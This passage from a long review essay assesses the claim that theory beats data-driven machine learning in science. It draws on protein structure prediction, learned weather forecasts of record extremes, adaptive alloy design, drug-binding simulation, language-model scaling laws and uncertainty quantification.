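This supports the warning about interpolation, because a cliff molecule may have a close relative in the training data. But the same methods are useful on many other molecules, so the landscape is better described as smooth with some cliffs than as a fractal. Chemists still want to know where the cliffs are, because they are looking for small changes that make a drug ten times as potent.

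Predicting the shapes of proteins looked at least as difficult. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into one particular shape out of an astronomical number of conceivable ones. In 2020, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted these shapes in a blind competition with a median backbone error of about one ångström, less than the width of a carbon atom. Its developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 2 is the clearest case of a fitted model succeeding on a biological problem where the 2016 argument implied it would fail.

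AlphaFold 2 drew on existing biological knowledge, though, so it was not blind big data. It was trained on structures that laboratories had determined over decades, and its inputs included the sequences of related proteins from other species. Biologists already had an evolutionary reason to think these sequences mattered, because two positions in a chain that tend to mutate together often touch in the folded protein.

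The paper's doubts have more support when applied to newer programs that predict how a protein and a drug molecule fit together. In *AI needs physics more than physics needs AI*, Coveney and Highfield (2026) object that predictions from four of these programs, including AlphaFold 3, sometimes violate the laws of physics and chemistry. They cite a 2025 study by Masters, Mahmoud and Lill, who took a protein that binds the small molecule ATP and replaced the amino acids that hold ATP in place. The programs still tended to put ATP in its old position. When bulky amino acids filled the pocket, some predictions had overlapping atoms.

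In 2025 Škrinjar and colleagues tested whether such programs had "moved beyond memorisation", using about 2,600 protein–drug structures published after the programs' training data ended. Accuracy fell sharply as the structures became less like the training examples. But in February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug-discovery company that grew out of DeepMind, reported that its newer system was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the cases in this benchmark least like the training examples.

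### Learned weather forecasts

Weather forecasting was one of the 2016 paper's main examples of theory outperforming data. Coveney and colleagues point out that forecasters solve the equations of fluid flow and do much better than they would by "averaging historic records of that day's weather". But that average is a weak baseline, because it leaves out current conditions.

A learned weather model takes the current state of the whole atmosphere, predicts the state 6 to 24 hours later, and feeds that prediction back in to forecast further ahead. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, note that about 40 years of records are enough to train such a model, although an earlier estimate for data-driven forecasting was 10^30 years. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on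 record breaking heat*, compared Google's WeatherNext 2 with the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts' physics-based ensemble, a set of forecasts that shows the range of likely outcomes. Three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 scored 25 percent better on temperature over land. Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that as of September, DeepMind's model was the most accurate at predicting hurricane tracks in 2026, ahead of the US National Hurricane Center.

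Theory still plays a large part in this success. The usual training set, ERA5, is a reconstruction of past weather that blends observations with the output of a physics-based model, which fills in where measurements are missing. Wessel and colleagues add that most learned forecasters also start from an estimate of current conditions made with a physics-based system, though the first to work directly from observations are appearing. The new models can forecast the weather without solving the equations of motion, but their success doesn't show that meteorology could have done without those equations.

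### Record-breaking weather

Record-breaking weather is a natural test of extrapolation. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) examined every case in 2020 when heat, cold or wind at a place on land broke the ERA5 record for that place and month from 1979 to 2017, including 162,751 cases for heat. The European Centre's main physics-based model, HRES, had smaller errors than three leading learned models at almost every forecast length. As Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield would have expected, the learned models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the record, as if their predictions had a soft cap.

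Part of the result, however, comes from what those models were trained to predict. Suppose the record is 40°C and the best possible forecast for tomorrow is a bell curve centred on 38°C with a standard deviation of 2°C. There is a 16 percent chance of a record, but a model trained to minimise squared error should predict 38°C. If the temperature reaches 41°C, that forecast will look 3°C too low. Looking only at record days will reveal such errors even if every forecast was the best possible, and the errors will be larger on days that break the record by more. Zhang and colleagues were aware of this problem, and HRES still performed better when they selected cases by the forecast instead of the outcome.

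Six months later, Biegert, Zhang (who had led the earlier study) and colleagues found in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) that the ranking depended on the measure. Their figures for heat records in 2022 show why.

| Model | Records missed | Record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| HRES (physics-based) | 47% | 65% |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% |
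| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% |

HRES missed fewer records partly because it predicted about one and a half times as many as occurred. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much worse a missed heatwave is than a false alarm. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) applied the same statistical correction to the models' forecasts before scoring them, and found that the learned models then had greater potential accuracy on records.

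Comparing ensembles avoids much of the difficulty, because an ensemble can assign a record a probability, such as 16 percent. Wessel and colleagues found that 39 to 45 percent of the heat records in 2022 were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 9 to 17 percent for WeatherNext 2 and 11 to 21 percent for another learned ensemble. A routine statistical correction reduced the physics-based figure to 9 to 16 percent, but that ensemble still did worse than the learned ones on scores that also count false alarms. The gap was smaller when the forecasts were compared with thermometer readings at weather stations. There, 62 to 63 percent of records were hotter than every member of the physics-based ensemble, compared with 50 to 52 percent for the learned ensembles.

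Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the record*, tested four learned ensembles on the same year and found that their advantage over the physics-based ensemble on heat grew as the threshold rose further above the old record. The evidence is thin at the most extreme threshold, which had only 28 cases, and much of the gain came from fewer false alarms. Results for wind were mixed, and one small model did clearly worse than the physics-based ensemble. The rankings also depended on which dataset was used as the truth, because that choice favours models trained on the same dataset. Even so, Coveney and Highfield's statement in January 2026 that AI cannot forecast events beyond its training data is too strong.

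A local record may not require much extrapolation, since a temperature that is new for London is ordinary in Madrid, and a model trained on the whole globe has data from both. Sun and colleagues tested this in 2025 by removing strong hurricanes from a model's training data. With none left anywhere in the world, the model badly underestimated the strongest storms, but when they removed strong storms from only one ocean basin, it could still forecast them there. The model could apply patterns from one region to another but could not extrapolate from weaker storms to stronger ones, an example of the failure that the 2016 paper describes.

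### The missing butterfly effect

Coveney and Highfield also object that machine-learned weather models cannot simulate the butterfly effect, which here means something stronger than ordinary chaos. Under the rule 4x(1 − x), small errors double at the same average rate whatever their size, so each halving of the measurement error extends the forecast by about the same time. In the atmosphere, smaller errors grow faster because they begin in small, quick-changing features and spread to larger ones. Each halving then extends the forecast by less than the last, and there is a limit to how far ahead anyone can forecast.

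Hassanzadeh and colleagues confirm that learned models miss this effect. The models are chaotic, but their small errors grow at the same rate whatever their size. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) cites a similar finding for GenCast, a learned ensemble that seems to underestimate error growth at very large and very small scales. Some learned models can also run backwards. One that Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained could "predict" the weather up to 6.5 days into the past, compared with 9.1 days into the future. Physical equations fail almost immediately when run in reverse, because friction and mixing destroy information about earlier states.

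So these models are not faithful simulations of the atmosphere, and scientists should not rely on them to find out how predictable the weather is. But the missing butterfly effect does not make their forecasts worse. Pangu-Weather has versions that step forward 24 hours or one hour at a time. When Hassanzadeh and colleagues ran the one-hour version continuously, its small errors grew much more like those in a physics-based model, but its forecasts stayed useful for 2.0 days instead of 9.3.

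They got a similar result in a simple artificial system with slow, large-scale variables and fast, small-scale ones. A network trained on complete data reproduced the rapid growth of errors, but its forecasts of the large-scale variables were about seven times worse than those of a network trained on the large scales alone. They explain that a network trained on coarse data can learn the usual influence of the small scales without tracking them, so it doesn't pick up their errors.

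Theorists had once made a similar simplification by hand. Hosni and Vulpiani recount that the weather forecasting equations Lewis Fry Richardson proposed about a century ago were correct but too detailed, because they also described fast waves that hardly affect the weather. Numerical forecasting became practical after Jule Charney and John von Neumann saw that it needed equations that left out those waves.

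## Theory-led research and the paper's reception

Charney and von Neumann made weather forecasting practical by working out what they could ignore. Coveney and colleagues want researchers to use theory to do the same in biology, before collecting data. They think mechanistic theories should be the "architect of the experimental design process", and they point to a few projects that already work this way.

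### Choosing the next experiment

Their main example is a search for new alloys at Los Alamos National Laboratory. In *Accelerated search for materials with targeted properties by adaptive design*, Xue, Balachandran and colleagues (2016) looked for a better shape-memory alloy, a metal that returns to its original shape when heated. These alloys switch between two crystal structures, at a higher temperature when heated than when cooled. The gap between the two temperatures is linked to metal fatigue, so the group tried to shrink it by replacing some of the nickel in a nickel–titanium alloy with copper, iron and palladium. Varying the composition in steps of 0.1 percent gave 797,504 possible recipes, and the group had made and measured 22 of them.

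They described each alloy by six properties of its atoms, such as size and number of valence electrons, because earlier research had linked these to the gap. Then they fitted a standard machine learning model to the 22 alloys, and refitted it to 1,000 random resamplings of the same data. For every untested recipe, the average of the 1,000 predictions gave a best guess μ, and their spread gave an uncertainty σ. A formula combined the two into the improvement the group could expect from making that alloy:

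expected improvement = σ[φ(z) + zΦ(z)], where z = (μ* − μ)/σ

Here μ* is the smallest gap so far, φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the area to its left. The smallest gap among the 22 alloys was 3.15 K. A recipe with a predicted gap of 3.0 K and an uncertainty of 0.1 K has an expected improvement of 0.15 K, while one with a predicted gap of 3.5 K and an uncertainty of 1 K has an expected improvement of 0.25 K. The second recipe is the better one to test, even though its predicted gap is larger than the record, because its true gap could be much smaller.

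The group used a slight variant of this formula to choose four alloys, made them, added the results to the data, refitted the model and chose four more. After nine rounds they had made 36 alloys, and 14 of them beat the old record. The best, from the sixth round, had a gap of 1.84 K. A statistical test showed that the new alloys were better than the original 22, though the group did not compare them with 36 alloys that experienced metallurgists would have picked.

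This is an odd example for a paper against curve fitting, because the model that chose the experiments was a fitted curve. *TiZrHf-Based B2-B19′/B19-High Entropy Shape Memory Alloys*, a 2026 review, describes the search in its section on machine learning. Theory was used mainly to choose the six properties. There was a more mechanistic theory, under which the gap should be small if the two crystal structures fit together without strain, but checking the fit requires measuring the crystal, so someone has to make the alloy first. The search was also easier than it sounds, because only three quantities varied across the 797,504 recipes. Twenty-two examples would have been almost useless for a problem involving 20,000 genes.

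The Higgs search had a still narrower target, more specific than any that a theory in biology provides. For any given mass, the Standard Model of particle physics predicted how often collisions would produce the particle and what it would decay into, so the mass was the main unknown.

Dougherty's work on gene networks is more relevant, because it starts from incomplete theory. Genes switch one another on and off, and researchers often don't know all the connections. Dougherty and his co-workers ranked possible experiments by how much each would reduce the uncertainty that matters for designing a drug. If two possible networks call for the same drug, researchers don't need to find out which is right. Somebody still has to list the possible networks, but this is the paper's clearest example of using theory to decide which data to collect.

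### Simulating how drugs bind

Coveney's own example is a method for predicting how strongly a drug will bind to a protein. A computer simulates the two molecules atom by atom, using Newton's laws of motion. The motion is chaotic, so Coveney averages over many runs. If single runs scattered by 2 kilocalories per mole, the average of 25 would scatter by 0.4. That is precise enough to be useful, because a tenfold difference in binding strength corresponds to about 1.4. Averaging does not reduce errors in the assumed forces between atoms, because every run has the same errors.

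Coveney and colleagues report that these calculations take a few hours on a powerful computer and that they show how to design "an ideal drug" from a person's genetic make-up. The claim about an ideal drug is an exaggeration, because a drug that binds well may still be toxic or may never reach the protein.

Learned methods are now serious competitors to physics-based simulations. In June 2025 the developers of Boltz-2, a neural network that predicts binding strength, reported that it approached the accuracy of such simulations and ran about a thousand times faster. Coveney and his co-workers combined the two approaches in 2024 by linking REINVENT, a machine learning program that proposes new molecules, to simulations that ranked the proposals by binding strength. This resembles the Los Alamos search, with simulations in place of laboratory experiments. The combination makes sense because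 the learned model can propose molecules with little computation, while the simulation does not need data on similar molecules.

### The funding proposal

Coveney and colleagues end the paper by asking funders to divert "a substantial portion" of the money for gathering and processing data towards finding the laws of biology. They blame the shortage of theory partly on the culture of the field. They write that leading journals publish very little theoretical work and that too few biology students learn the mathematics of dynamical systems.

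Coveney and Dougherty both do the kind of modelling that would benefit from the proposal, and the paper cites their results as evidence that such modelling is promising. This is a reason to want better evidence than the paper gives, though it does not make the proposal wrong. Coveney, Dougherty and Highfield do not say how large the portion of funding should be, or compare what the same money has achieved in each kind of research. They also concede that useful models of the whole human body are decades away.

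The later history of protein research counts against the proposal. AlphaFold's inputs included sequences that researchers had collected in bulk from soil and sea water, the kind of collecting Anderson praised in 2008. Few of those researchers could have known that their data would help predict the shapes of proteins. Funders who insisted on a theory of which data matter might have rejected their projects.

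### Could data mining produce general relativity?

Dougherty had asked in an earlier book whether anyone really believes that data mining could produce the general theory of relativity, and the 2016 paper repeats the question. The question is a good one because Einstein had so little data. The main unexplained observation was a drift in Mercury's orbit of 43 arcseconds per century, and more measurements of planetary positions would not have led him to the idea that gravity is the curvature of spacetime.

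Newton's law of gravity is an easier test. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted orbits in unfamiliar solar systems almost perfectly. To find out whether it had also learned Newton's law, they trained it further on a sample of the forces acting on the planets and searched for the formula that best described its predictions.

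Newton's formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. For one set of solar systems, the network's answers fitted F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not include the distance. For each of four other sets, they fitted a different wrong formula. When Vafa and colleagues gave a comparison model the masses and relative positions directly, the same procedure recovered the correct law.

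Coveney and Highfield use this result as evidence that prediction does not lead to understanding. They add that the network could have found the law by taking the second derivative of the trajectories. With positions r recorded at intervals Δt, the acceleration is approximately

a(t) ≈ [r(t + Δt) − 2r(t) + r(t − Δt)] / Δt²

so three successive positions are enough to estimate it. But a network that works from a thousand earlier positions can simply continue the curve, and nothing in its training rewards it for calculating forces.

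Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, showed that small changes to the network greatly changed what it learned. The original network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated neighbouring bins as unrelated labels, so it had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The new network fitted ellipses to the orbits, as Kepler had. When they also restricted its input to the most recent positions, it developed an internal representation of Newton's forces.

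None of these changes refers to gravity, so the theory that a network needs can be quite general. But Liu and colleagues already knew the law they were looking for, and they tried restricting the network to recent positions because Newton's law has this form. Someone facing an unknown law would have to guess which restrictions to impose and how to recognise success.

A more direct test of Dougherty's question would be to train a language model only on texts from before Einstein and see whether it arrives at relativity. Keeping later knowledge out is difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) tested such historical models on 2,344 events from 1700 to 2025. The models generally kept to their cutoff dates, but the tests could not rule out leaks, since even a correct answer about an early event might come from a modern account of it.

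According to The Decoder, the AI researcher Tom Zahavy thinks a language model could probably derive general relativity if given Einstein's assumptions, but could not invent those assumptions. His position is better than Dougherty's rhetorical question because he identifies the step that data mining lacks and accepts that machines may do the rest.

### Outside uptake and the authors' sequels

Hosni and Vulpiani took up the paper's argument and improved on it in their 2017 work on forecasting. Coveney has continued the argument with several collaborators. He and the physicist Sauro Succi wrote the 2018 paper on big data that drew on Calude and Longo's theorem, and they turned to language models in 2025. Coveney and Highfield's January 2026 article cites the original paper and the work with Succi, who was also the journal editor who handled the article. Coveney's later papers develop the argument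 but are not independent support for it.

The work on language models has attracted direct criticism. A large language model is a neural network trained to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a text. Its loss measures how badly it does, and is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the words that actually follow. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI found that the loss falls as a power of the resources used:

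L(N) = A/N^α

where N can be the number of parameters, the amount of data or the computing cost, and A is a constant. To divide the loss by k, the developer has to multiply N by k^(1/α). Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, observe that the measured exponents are all below 0.1, and compare them with those of ordinary scientific computing.

| Method | Exponent α | Resources to halve the error | Resources to cut it tenfold |
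|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation on a one-dimensional grid | 2 | 1.4 times | 3.2 times |
| Random sampling (Monte Carlo) | 0.5 | 4 times | 100 times |
| Language model, generous estimate | 0.1 | 1,024 times | 10 billion times |
| Language model, computing cost | 0.05 | about 1 million times | 10²⁰ times |

At an exponent of 0.1, halving the loss takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times the resources. Coveney and Succi conclude that enlarging language models cannot make them reliable enough for science. They attribute the low exponents partly to the spurious correlations that Calude and Longo describe. That explanation is no more convincing here than it was for gene studies, but the arithmetic does not depend on it.

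Critics object that some of the loss can never be removed. After "She opened the door and saw a", many words are possible, and even a perfect model could not know which one the writer chose. If L₀ is this permanent floor, the law should be

L(N) = L₀ + B/N^α

and with the floor included, later measurements put α at about 1/3. Halving the removable part of the loss then takes only 2³ = 8 times the resources.

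Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, reply that scaling remains uneconomic even with the floor included. As N grows, the floor makes up more of the remaining loss, so the total again falls very slowly. Suppose the floor is a tenth of the starting loss, so that L = 0.1 + 0.9/N^(1/3). At N = 1,000,000 the total is 0.109. With eight times the resources it is 0.1045, an improvement of only 4 percent.

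But in the same example the removable part has halved, from 0.009 to 0.0045. The total has barely changed because most of it comes from the unpredictability of language, which is not a mistake by the model and which no method could reduce. So the critics have the stronger argument here, although even by their figures a tenfold cut in the removable part takes 1,000 times the resources.

Succi and colleagues also cite a theory in which the exponent is about 4/d, where d is the number of independent dimensions in the data. For language, d is around 100, which gives 0.04. But they describe the formula as a lower bound, so it cannot show that the exponent is small.

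Coveney and Succi's argument is weakest where it links loss to usefulness. They acknowledge that loss is not the same as error, and that a slightly wrong next word often does no harm. They also limit their argument to plain language models. This excludes reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, and agents, which carry out longer tasks. Much of the later progress has come from these systems.

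### Why proofs are easier to check than cells

In mathematics, an unreliable model can produce reliable results. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, by writing proofs in a formal language that a computer can check. The checker accepts a proof only if each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so an accepted proof is reliable however many mistakes the model made before finding it.

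If a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of 1,000, about 4,600 independent attempts give it a 99 percent chance of finding at least one. The checker will then identify the correct proof. The developer needs enough computing power to make the attempts, but doesn't need to cut the model's error rate to nearly zero. Coveney and Succi don't account for this possibility in their calculations.

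Biology has no such checker. If one drug candidate in 1,000 works, and a laboratory test wrongly passes 5 percent of the others, testing 4,600 candidates will produce about 230 false successes alongside four or five real ones. Further tests can separate them, but these take time, and the last ones must be done on patients. Also, a proof establishes only what follows from its assumptions. If a model proved a theorem about the equations of fluid flow, researchers would still need measurements to find out how well those equations describe blood in an artery.

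Coveney and Highfield wrote in January 2026 that AI had shortened drug discovery by several months, and in some cases by up to a year, but that no molecule discovered by AI had yet received full regulatory approval. They present this as a sign of hype. Slow testing would also explain the lack of approvals, since even an excellent candidate needs years of trials.

### Big AI and its error bars

Coveney and Highfield's remedy is "Big AI", their name for combining physics-based theory with machine learning. One existing method of this kind is the physics-informed neural network, which pays a penalty during training for breaking a known equation. For the epidemic model described earlier, the network would have to minimise

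error on case counts + w × average of (dI/dt − βSI/N + γI)²

where w sets how much the equation matters. Even where there are no case counts, the network then has a reason to predict a plausible epidemic.

Coveney and Highfield want to go further by building conservation laws into the networks and using parameters that correspond to physical quantities. Their 15-year plan also includes quantum and analogue computers, which carry separate risks. They admit that the approach needs well-understood equations and may struggle in economics and the social sciences. Much of biology may pose the same problem, since the 2016 paper found few universal laws there, if any. Big AI is therefore most promising where theory is already strong, and biology would still need the new theory that the 2016 paper called for.

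One part of the programme does not depend on such laws. Coveney and Highfield complain that neural networks rarely give trustworthy estimates of their own uncertainty, which a doctor would need before acting on a prediction. Edeling and Coveney (2026), in *Scalable AI Uncertainty Quantification via Generalized Laplace Active Subspaces*, published a method for this in October. They start with a trained network and look for the few combinations of weights, or connection strengths, that most affect how well it fits the data. They then vary the weights at random along these directions, and the spread of the resulting predictions gives an error bar. Along direction j, the variance of the random changes is

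σⱼ² = 1 / (βλⱼ + 1/σ₀²)

where λⱼ measures how sharply the fit worsens in that direction, σ₀² is the variance assumed before seeing the data, and β is the weight given to the data. In the standard version β grows with the number of examples, so the variance shrinks as data accumulate. Edeling and Coveney leave out that growth.

Edeling and Coveney tested the method on the strength of concrete, a subject close to Coveney's 1996 work on cement. The dataset had 1,030 samples, and the network had about a million weights. With only three directions, the 90 percent error bars covered 90 percent of the held-back examples, as intended. The standard version covered about 60 percent even with 50 directions. But they had kept adding directions until the error bars covered 90 percent of those same examples, so this was not a separate test. The examples also came from the same dataset as the training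 data, so the result doesn't show whether the error bars would be wide enough for a new kind of concrete.

The method did less well on a language model in the REINVENT software that writes chemical structures as strings of characters. With the model's original weights, 8,692 of 10,000 strings described valid molecules. Varying the weights along one direction reduced this to 6,863, and varying them along three directions reduced it to 4,435. Edeling and Coveney had not expected better predictions, because the model's probabilities were already reasonably accurate, and they treated the experiment as a test of the model's sensitivity. They leave large language models, which are often overconfident after fine-tuning, to future work.
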